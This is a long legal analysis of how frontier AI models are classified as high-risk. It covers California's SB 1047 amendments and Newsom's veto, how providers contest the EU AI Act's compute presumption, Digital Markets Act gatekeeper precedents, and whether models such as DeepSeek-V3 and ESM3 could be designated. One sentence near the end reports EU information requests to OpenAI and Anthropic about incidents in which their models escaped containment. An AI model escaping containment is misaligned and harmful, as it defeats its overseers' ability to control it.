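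Lawmakers softened the bill again in August. Their amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Anthropic had suggested some of the changes, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

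Reasonable assurance requires a developer to have evidence that its model is acceptably safe, while the new standard, reasonable care, requires only that the developer has behaved sensibly, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

The amendment probably also shifted the burden of persuasion. Under the February version, a developer had to rule out dangerous capabilities in its model to escape the duties. By the end of August, the attorney general would probably have had to prove that the developer was careless, as a plaintiff must in an ordinary negligence case. To obtain a fine, the attorney general would probably also have had to prove that harm had occurred or was imminent.

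### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to deciding which models to regulate by their cost and training compute.

Newsom thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

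Earlier drafts had partly answered both complaints. Until 5 June, the bill covered models that matched larger ones with less compute, although a specialised model might have escaped that clause by scoring poorly on general benchmarks. Until 20 June, a large model without dangerous abilities could be exempt from most of the duties. The Legislature removed both provisions, at least partly in response to industry criticism, and the bill it sent the governor based coverage only on compute and cost.

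Even with the exemption, the bill would not have fully satisfied Newsom, because he wanted to consider how people use a system as well as what it can do. The bill would still have covered a model able to help with a weapon, even if its owner used it only to answer customers' emails. His approach was closer to that of the EU, which lists high-risk uses.

Mowshowitz replies in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that developers must make such systems safe in the first place, because nobody can enforce restrictions on what users do with them later. This is persuasive for weapons and cyberattacks, since a malicious user won't declare a high-risk use. Newsom's point about small models is a fair criticism of compute as a measure of danger, but it supports covering more models, not leaving the largest ones unregulated. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, which also used a threshold of 10^26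 operations.

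## Contesting the EU presumption: the procedure and the standard of proof

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, but it has to persuade the European Commission. The exemption that California lawmakers removed would have let developers clear their own models. Article 52(1) to (3) of the AI Act outlines the procedure, and the Commission supplied most of the detail in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

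### The two-week notice

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). For a newly trained model, that requirement is currently the compute threshold.

A provider must notify once it knows that its model will meet the threshold, so the deadline often falls before training. The European Commission expects a provider to notify within two weeks if its estimate before the main training run is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the provider must track the model's compute throughout its life, including any later fine-tuning, and notify if the total will exceed the threshold.

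The notice can be short. The provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it reached that figure and where it approximated.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission may designate the model as a systemic-risk model and fine the provider. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not lawfully delay them.

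### What the provider can argue

The provider may file "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notice to show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk.

The European Commission wants providers to support arguments about capabilities with benchmark results, or with forecasts of those results if they haven't finished training the model. A provider can forecast the results with a scaling analysis, in which it trains a series of small models, plots their scores against the compute used, and extends the curve to the compute planned for the full model.

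The Commission strongly advises providers to add any other information that bears on the model's abilities. This includes the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how the provider selected and processed its data, the training techniques, and the kinds of input and output. It also includes the tools the provider expects the model to use and the expected context length (how much text the model can take in at once).

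The Commission also considers the compute, including how far it exceeds the threshold. A provider presumably has an easier case with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than with one at 8 × 10^25 FLOP that has the same forecast scores.

Arguing that a frontier model poses no systemic risk is much harder. The Commission gives no example of such a model, and it rejects the argument most providers would want to use, that their safeguards keep the risk low. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce, so safeguards can help a provider meet its duty to reduce risk but don't exempt it from that duty. Early drafts of SB 1047 had a similar rule. Without that argument, it isn't obvious what a provider could say, since a general-purpose model that matches the frontier is unlikely to be harmless in everything it can do.

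### The decision, and the duties in the meantime

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The provider may also consult its file, except for other parties' business secrets. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

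Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for that decision. A provider that loses can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

Filing arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the European Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has owed the duties since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. This is odd when the arguments were about the model's capabilities, because accepting them implies that the model never belonged in the systemic-risk class. A provider that the Commission fined for a breach while the decision was pending would have a fairly good case in court.

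Acceptance is also conditional. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then turn the acceptance into a rejection. It can also later designate the model on other grounds.

The moving standard of "the most advanced models" makes it harder to prepare a case, because no particular score guarantees success and a rival may release a model that changes the comparison. As the most advanced models improve, the case for a model that stays the same gets stronger, but its provider may have no chance to present that case. The provider must file its arguments with the notice, and the Commission compares the model with others as they stand at that time. Article 52(5) lets a provider request reassessment after six months, but only if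 the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4). A provider whose model entered the class through the compute presumption has no express right to contest the classification again once competitors have overtaken the model.

### A 2 × 10^25 FLOP model behind the frontier

Suppose a company plans a model with 220 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (220 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

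The provider approves the training plan on 1 March, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. Training starts on 1 April on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 50 percent utilisation, the run takes about 93 days and crosses 10^25 FLOP in mid-May.

In March there is no model to test. The company trains several small versions, extrapolates, and files these forecasts with its notice.

| Benchmark | Company's forecast | Best model available in March |
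|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 72 | 95 |
| Programming | 45 | 83 |
| Long tasks with tools | 20 | 70 |
| Translation between EU languages | 91 | 90 |

The first three rows support the company strongly. By now, its compute is only weak evidence against it.

The translation forecast is hard to assess because the Act doesn't specify whether a model has to match the most advanced models on every capability or only on some. If one benchmark were enough, almost any model with a speciality would qualify. If a model had to match them on every benchmark, one that led the world in biology could fail to qualify because it translated poorly. A sensible official would probably give most weight to capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and so wouldn't count good translation against the company.

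The Commission should be more concerned about what happens after the main training run. A forecast from small, unfinished models may leave out the effect of later training that teaches the model to reason and use tools. Suppose the company's experiments suggest that this later training would raise the score on long tasks from 20 to 40. The company should include that estimate, because without it the Commission would be deciding on incomplete information. Even at 40, the model would trail the best one by 30 points, and the company's challenge ought to succeed.

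When the company wins matters almost as much as whether it wins. The extra duties never begin if the Commission accepts the arguments by early May, but if it accepts them on 1 September, the duties will have applied since mid-May, through the end of training and perhaps the launch. An early filing is therefore more likely to spare the company the extra work entirely, but it has to rely on forecasts alone.

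A year later, further training raises the company's score on long tasks to 68, while the best competitor has reached 85. The company probably has to notify again, because the Commission's acceptance depended on a much lower score. The Commission would now compare the 68 with the competitor's 85, so the company could still win, but it would trail by 17 points instead of 30.

### Does the provider have to produce evidence or persuade?

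The forecasts in the example would satisfy almost any standard. In a closer case, the result could depend on how much the provider has to prove, and the Act and the guidelines describe this differently.

The European Commission writes that the provider should bear "the burden of adducing evidence" that the presumption should not apply, and that it will assess whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question this presumption". An American lawyer would read the first phrase as a burden of production, and the second also seems to require less than disproof. But under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects the arguments if they are insufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which sounds like a burden of persuasion. If an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has high-impact capabilities, the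 provider has called the presumption into question in the ordinary sense of the words, but has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risk.

One way to reconcile the texts is to apply them to different arguments. Read literally, Article 52(2) covers only a model that already "meets the condition" of having high-impact capabilities. The "demonstrate" standard would then apply to a provider that concedes the capabilities but denies the risk, and the milder "manifestly" test would apply to one that denies the capabilities. The guidelines partly fit this reading, since the Commission mentions the "manifestly" test only for arguments about capabilities. But in recital 112 of the Act, printed on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* page, the legislators wrote that a model over the threshold should be presumed to be a systemic-risk model, which suggests that they had a single presumption and a single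 rebuttal in mind.

The word "and" in Article 52(3) also causes difficulty. The Commission must reject arguments that both are insufficiently substantiated and fail to demonstrate the provider's point. The Act doesn't expressly cover arguments that are well substantiated but fall just short of demonstrating it. A provider in that position could claim that the Commission has no duty to reject its arguments. The Commission would answer that Article 52(2) requires arguments "to demonstrate" the point, so arguments that fail to do so aren't sufficiently substantiated.

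The burden of persuasion probably shifts to the provider as well, as it does under Morgan's theory. The Act prevails over the guidelines, and it uses the verb "demonstrate". Article 52 also provides no later stage at which the Commission would have to prove its own case. The Commission took the phrase about "adducing evidence" almost word for word from an older EU law on which the courts have already ruled, so the phrase doesn't really reflect a choice between American theories.

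### The clause in the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, provides a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and has an entrenched position. These conditions are hard to measure, so the law presumes them from numbers:

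- For market impact, the company needs EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and must offer the service in at least three member states.
- For a gateway, the service needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- For an entrenched position, it must have reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

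Under Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act, a company that meets the numerical thresholds may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," it doesn't satisfy the underlying conditions. Article 52(2) of the AI Act repeats those words. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission may reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If the arguments meet that standard, the Commission may open a market investigation, which normally takes about five months.

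According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the Commission may in practice accept the arguments outright, reject them and designate the company, or investigate.

### TikTok's failed rebuttal

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, brought the leading case. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance notified the Commission in July 2023 but argued that TikTok was not a gatekeeper. It pointed out that its EU turnover was low, most of its market value came from China, and TikTok's users also used competing apps. The Commission rejected these arguments without an investigation and designated ByteDance that September.

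The General Court (2024) upheld the decision on 17 July 2024. It first ruled that a company's evidence need not consist of figures but must relate directly to at least one of the presumptions. Economic arguments about market definition or efficiency are excluded. The Commission had relied on a recital listing relevant evidence, and the court ruled that this list wasn't exhaustive. For the presumption of an entrenched position, the list's only item was the number of years the company had met the thresholds, which is also what triggers the presumption, so no company could have rebutted it if other evidence didn't count.

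ByteDance also argued that mere doubts, or prima facie evidence, should be enough to make the Commission investigate, but the court disagreed. It concluded from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question. It accepted that a company need not disprove a presumption conclusively. It also described the company as the party "on which the burden of proof lies", although the recital it was applying mentions only a burden of "adducing evidence". If the court reads the Commission's AI guidelines in the same way, their milder wording won't help a provider much.

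According to Wolters Kluwer, ByteDance won one point when the court found the Commission wrong to treat low EU turnover as irrelevant, since it could help show that a company's worldwide value meant little in Europe. But ByteDance had offered no evidence that it couldn't use its Chinese wealth to strengthen TikTok in the EU. The court also gave little weight to the use of competing apps, because many people had been on Facebook and Instagram before TikTok arrived. It held that a company can't present rebuttal evidence for the first time in court.

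ByteDance appealed, and in October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal (Schrepel 2026, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). Biondi kept the General Court's standard but called its emphasis on the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. He said the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He added that once a company meets that standard, the Commission has no discretion and must open an investigation. His opinion covers only part of the appeal and doesn't bind the Court, which has yet to give judgment.

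Schrepel objects that the "high degree of plausibility" standard has almost no basis in earlier law. He searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase and found it only in the ByteDance judgment. In ordinary EU competition cases, the authority bears the burden of proof and a company may bring new evidence to the General Court. Biondi reads the Digital Markets Act as instead placing the burden on the company and requiring it to submit all its rebuttal material with its notification.

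For AI, the first half of this complaint is fairly weak, because the provider has the model and the Commission doesn't. The second half is stronger, because a provider may have to file before its model exists. If it could never add to that filing, the Commission would base its decision on forecasts even after test results were available.

### Rebuttals that worked

The Commission has accepted several rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act. In September 2023 it agreed without a market investigation that Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gateways, although each met the numerical thresholds. It investigated Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing search engine and advertising service before deciding not to designate any of them. According to Wolters Kluwer, every company whose rebuttal reached a market investigation succeeded. The Commission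 investigates only arguments that it already finds strong, so this success rate doesn't mean that rebuttal is easy.

The evidence on Edge is public because a competitor, the Norwegian browser company Opera, challenged the Commission's decision. The General Court dismissed Opera's action on 2 September 2026, agreeing that Microsoft had demonstrated that Edge was not an important gateway (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24*, 2026).

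Microsoft's most useful evidence was that Edge, despite its many users, accounted for only 5.8 percent of web page views in Europe in December 2022, against 59 percent for Google's Chrome and 22 percent for Apple's Safari, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026). Opera objected that this was a prohibited argument about market definition. The court replied that a service's small scale relative to its competitors is directly relevant to whether it is an important gateway, and that user numbers don't automatically outweigh other evidence.

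Microsoft also cited its limited control over Edge. The browser uses Blink, an engine managed by the Chromium project, so Microsoft couldn't freely decide how Edge displays web pages.

Opera's best answer was that Microsoft installs Edge on every Windows computer and promotes it heavily. The court accepted the facts but considered their effect too small. Even on Windows computers, Edge had only 20 to 30 percent of browsing time, while Chrome had 50 to 60 percent. Bing, which depends heavily on Edge, had 3 to 5 percent of usage in the EU. The Commission had also questioned businesses and other market participants, and fewer than a third of them called Edge important or crucial.

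An AI provider could build a very similar case by admitting that its model exceeds an absolute threshold and showing how far the model trails its competitors. It might have an easier time than Microsoft, because the AI Act's own test is a comparison with other models. The Edge case also suggests that the Commission would check a provider's benchmark scores against other sources. PPC Land reports that the court held that the Commission must investigate diligently and consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably obtain, though it needn't search for everything.

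A provider that successfully contests the presumption might still face a court challenge. The court allowed Opera to sue because its browser competed closely with Edge and would probably have gained users if the Commission had designated Microsoft. A rival AI company might have standing on similar grounds, but a safety organisation would probably find it harder to show that the Commission's acceptance of a provider's arguments affected it individually.

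Some companies did better by attacking the Commission's analysis than by rebutting the presumption. In June 2026 the General Court rejected Meta's rebuttal for Messenger but annulled its designation for Facebook Marketplace, according to DeBandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation*. In July 2023, Meta had limited how many items each person could list on Marketplace, which may have removed all business sellers. The Commission relied mainly on figures from 2020 to 2022 and didn't explain how Marketplace still served businesses after the change. The court held that the Commission had to classify the service as it stood at the time of the decision.

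The Meta ruling could matter for AI because the European Commission plans to compare a model with the frontier "at the time of notification". If the Commission takes six months to decide, better models may have appeared by then, and the provider may have real test results instead of forecasts. The ruling isn't an exact precedent, because the error concerned what kind of service Marketplace was and the thresholds are measured over past years. But together with the duty to investigate diligently, it gives a provider good grounds to insist that the Commission consider newer evidence.

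In July 2026, the General Court upheld Apple's gatekeeper designation for the App Store and iOS and ruled its challenges over iMessage inadmissible, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Apple had already avoided designation for iMessage.

### Where the analogy fails

The word "manifestly" appears in the Digital Markets Act but not in Article 52 of the AI Act, and the Commission added it in its guidelines. The General Court based its high standard on "manifestly" and "exceptionally", and Biondi has since criticised the court's use of "exceptionally". A provider could therefore argue that the guidelines demand more than the AI Act does. This argument has some merit, but the Commission would reply that "able to demonstrate" is at least as strict.

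The two laws also differ in what a company gains by calling the presumption into question. Under the Digital Markets Act, it gets a market investigation. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission told the Court of Justice at the ByteDance hearing that the company still bears the burden of proof during that investigation. The AI Act has no such stage. If the Commission applied the "manifestly" test from its guidelines literally, a provider that raised a serious enough doubt would leave the systemic-risk class at once, which is a better result than ByteDance was seeking. The Commission is more likely to require the provider to show at the outset everything a platform has to show across both stages.

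Most of the evidence about platforms is historical, such as TikTok's user numbers for 2020 to 2022, but a provider that notifies the Commission before training can offer only predictions about its model. The meaning of "high degree of plausibility" is unclear when the central figure is an extrapolation. The Commission could accept a forecast provisionally, since its rule on changed facts already lets it reverse an acceptance once the model's actual scores are available.

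The timing is also harsher for AI providers. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission normally decides on designation within 45 working days, and a designated company has six months to comply. The AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission, and the provider's duties start when the model meets the condition. Court delays are much the same under either law, but they harm an AI provider more because its model may be obsolete before the case ends. ByteDance waited eight months for the first judgment on its challenge to designation, even with an expedited procedure. Its appeal is still pending more than three years after the designation. The judges also refused to suspend the designation in the meantime.

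### No known AI rebuttal

The July 2025 guidelines appear to be still in force and unrevised. The European Commission still links to them from its page on Article 52. That page shows the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026 and marks no changes to the article from the Digital Omnibus.

No AI provider is publicly known to have filed a rebuttal, but one may have done so privately. Article 52 only requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, not notices, arguments or decisions. Readers couldn't detect a rebuttal from the list, because a successful one would keep the model off it, like a model that never reached the threshold, and a failed one would leave the model on it, like a model whose provider never objected.

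Companies' incentives may explain the silence. Those with the most compute build the most advanced models and have little basis for contesting the presumption. A company further behind has a better case, but it must document for a regulator how far its product trails the competition, and it must carry out the duties while it waits for a decision. If it expects to release a stronger model within a year, it will need the same tests and security measures anyway.

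## Designating models below the EU compute threshold

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP or less triggers no presumption for its provider to rebut. The Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model but must justify the designation.

Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act covers a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are "equivalent" to the high-impact capabilities presumed of models above the compute threshold. The Commission decides whether a model qualifies, using criteria in Annex XIII. Under Article 52(4), it may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement.

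The difference in burden matters in close cases. Suppose two equally capable models were trained with 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the evidence on whether they match the frontier is evenly balanced. The model above the threshold probably stays in the class because its provider has failed to demonstrate otherwise, while the model below it stays out because the Commission can't conclude that it is equivalent.

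### What an alert does

The scientific panel may alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. Under the procedure described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which must give reasons and the relevant facts. The AI Office may then demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from the provider. If the panel needs information from a provider, a third of its members can authorise a request, which the Office may refuse to pass on.

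The panel can send an alert based on suspicion, but suspicion isn't enough to designate a model. An alert therefore doesn't require the provider to disprove anything, whereas reaching 10^25 FLOP does.

Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, which is slightly odd because an alert that a model meets the Article 51 conditions seems more relevant to classification. This probably makes no practical difference, since the Commission could respond to either kind of alert by acting on its own initiative.

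### The Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII tells the Commission to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use
- the model's reach among businesses in the EU
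- the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a minimum score. Its one presumption, kept from the November 2023 draft, is that a model has a high impact on the EU market through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This covers only one of the seven criteria, so it cannot by itself put a model in the class. The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act and has published outside experts' studies on how to identify high-impact capabilities and how to use reach as a criterion (European Commission, 2025).

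It's unclear how far wide use can make up for a model's modest capabilities. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or" impact, which suggests that the Commission could designate a mediocre model that half of Europe's companies depend on. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues argue that this definition ties even the Annex XIII criteria to the most advanced models. They reluctantly conclude that a risk counts as systemic only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than other models do. On that reading, the Commission would struggle to designate the older image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures, which Hacker and colleagues cite as an example of serious harm from less advanced models.

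A court might not adopt this reading, because it makes the words "or an impact" almost redundant. Still, a provider whose model was designated mainly for its popularity would have a credible argument on appeal.

### When the duties begin

The Commission has a separate power to designate a model whose provider should have notified it and didn't. The European Commission guidelines treat the two cases differently:

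| | Provider failed to notify | Model is equivalent to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 52(1) | Article 52(4) |
| What the Commission must establish | The model met the condition for notification, normally the compute threshold | The model has equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII |
| When the extra duties begin | When the model met the condition | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision |
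| Fine for not notifying | Possible | None, because the provider had no duty to notify |

Designation under Article 52(4) has no retroactive effect. A provider must wait six months after the designation decision to request reassessment, and must have objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since that decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

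The table leaves out the case of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best models available. Under Article 51(1)(a), its capabilities alone put it in the systemic-risk class, and the European Commission says the duties apply from that moment. But the Commission also says that, for now, only compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify. The provider could therefore be bound by all the other systemic-risk duties without having to tell anyone, and perhaps without realising it. The Commission could in theory pursue the provider for past breaches. It would probably prefer to designate the model and enforce the duties from then on, because it would struggle to justify fining a company for misjudging how its model compared with others.

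### DeepSeek-V3, an efficient model

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. The usual estimate of training compute counts the active parameters, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, which would put V3 well above it. Even if later training took 20 percent of the total, the share that Erben and colleagues cite for DeepSeek's R1, the total would be about 4.1 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

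V3 would therefore trigger no notification, and the Commission would have to make its own case for designating the model. If the Act's rules had applied when V3 was released, benchmarks would have been the best evidence, because the model's scores were close to those of the leading American models. The size of the model and its training data would also have supported designation.

The Commission would have found V3's reach harder to prove. Annex XIII counts registered users, but anyone can download V3's weights and run the model without registering. The Commission would have had to estimate V3's reach from user numbers for DeepSeek's own app and from the companies that host the model for others.

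The AI Office may also lack documentation. The documentation exemption for open-source models ends if the model has systemic risk, which is what the Office would be trying to determine. The Office could still demand information, but it might be asking for records that the provider never had to write.

The case for designation also weakens over time. V3 is now far behind the best models, so a designation based on its capabilities would probably fail today, and the Commission would have to rely on its impact. Delay favours the provider below the threshold, unlike above it, because the provider has no extra obligations until the Commission decides and may have replaced the model by then.

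### The argument for designating ESM3

The most detailed argument for using this power concerns ESM3, a protein-design model made by EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the other two are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

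In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the AI Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 now but should. They would prefer the Commission to designate the model and revise its guidelines.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so proponents of designating ESM3 first have to show that it is one. They argue that a model can be general within a single field. ESM3 generates new sequences, predicts structures, labels functions and helps improve a design over several rounds, and other software can build on all of these abilities. They also cite a recital in the Act under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Finally, they note that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that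 legislators were thinking about biological risk.

Their evidence of risk comes from a "biorisk chain", a list of seven steps that starts with forming the intention to attack and ends with releasing a pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. Making several steps easier can matter even if none becomes easy, because an attacker has to complete all of them.

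Qureshi and colleagues concede that these ratings are subjective. They based the ratings on ESM3's documentation and did not measure whether people get further with the model than without it. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. This evidence might be enough for an alert, which requires only a reason to suspect, but it's weak support for a designation. The ratings also don't show that ESM3 is equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models, which is the comparison the Act uses. A model can help with part of a weapons project without meeting that standard.

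There is a problem with the compute figure too. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. But it also says that this version has 1.4 billion parameters and that its training data came to 771 billion tokens, which implies far less:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

EvolutionaryScale would have had to train the small version on the data about 165 times to reach the higher figure, which more likely belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. The mistake matters because the argument about risk relies on the small version, which anyone can download and run without filters. Training that version took 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough sign of a general-purpose model.

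### Whether a protein model is general-purpose

The European Commission takes a narrower view of generality. Under its indicative criterion, a model must be trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission emphasizes language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Its examples of models outside the definition include ones trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to play chess or to model weather and physical systems.

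Qureshi and colleagues conclude from this that the guidelines offer no clear way to cover ESM3, but they overlook an exception that would help their case. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission could therefore designate ESM3 without changing the guidelines, provided that work on proteins includes a wide enough range of distinct tasks.

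A model built for biology probably isn't a general-purpose AI model under the Act. The Commission excludes weather models from the definition, even though a meteorologist could call forecasting rainfall and tracking hurricanes distinct tasks, just as a biologist would call predicting a structure and designing a sequence distinct. Read literally, the recital about a billion parameters would cover a large enough biological model, but it would cover a large enough weather model too. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the annex is for assessing models that are already general-purpose, such as a chatbot that can also read genetic data.

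The paper is more persuasive as a criticism of the Act than as an interpretation of it. The Commission could not designate a specialised model that made biological weapons much easier to build, however good the evidence. Qureshi and colleagues mention a direct remedy, amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. They consider this robust but slow. The American executive order of 2023 avoided the problem by setting a separate threshold for biological models, which the largest ESM3 model would have exceeded.

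### A panel that arrived late

In July 2025 the Commission was planning to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor general-purpose models until it gained its full investigative powers in August 2026, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. It had opened applications for the panel only in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel therefore had no members to issue alerts for ten of the twelve months the alerts were supposed to cover.

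The panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least 80 percent must come from countries in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association, with one to three from each country. Members can't have conflicts of interest with AI providers and must publicly declare their interests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

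The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. Members spent the afternoon setting priorities for the panel's work in areas such as cyber risk, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert, and none is publicly known.

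### No known designation and no public list

The Commission isn't known to have designated any model under either power. It also doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, although the rules for these models have applied since August 2025. The Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, but that could hardly justify not publishing one.

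The AI Office evidently has some idea of which models have systemic risk. When it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, it put additional questions to the providers of such models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Outsiders don't have that information, so a company that builds on someone else's model can't look up whether the model has systemic risk. A researcher who suspects that an efficient model has systemic risk despite falling below the threshold can't check whether the Commission has already dealt with it.

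The lack of designations so far isn't surprising, since the panel is six months old and the Commission has had its full powers for only four months. But designation is also the main way to catch a model whose provider has understated its compute, and the Commission has few ways to spot such a model from the outside. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

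## Whether those who modify a model inherit the presumption

A presumption applies to a model, but the resulting duties fall on a company, and several companies may have trained the same model in turn. For example, a bank might download an open model and train it further on its own records. If the law presumes that the original is dangerous, it must also specify whether the presumption covers the bank's version and which company is responsible for that version.

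### California's limits on fine-tuning

California lawmakers changed how SB 1047 treated companies that modify someone else's model three times while drafting the bill in 2024. In the early drafts, these companies had no duties. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, all the requirements fell on the original developer.

On 5 June lawmakers amended the bill so that a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of its original training compute no longer counted as a derivative of the original, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Later that month, amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with a fixed number of operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations now created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.

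In August they added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Mowshowitz had cited a rough price of $70 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million, so the compute limit would usually have been the harder one to reach at first. Once prices had fallen by more than half, the $10 million limit would have been harder to reach. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute limit but not the dollar limit.

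Calvin explained that a person had to use the whole amount of compute personally to become a developer. Open models may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning, and lawmakers didn't want that earlier work to count against the next user. He expected ordinary common law to apply to people who split a large run between them to stay under the limit.

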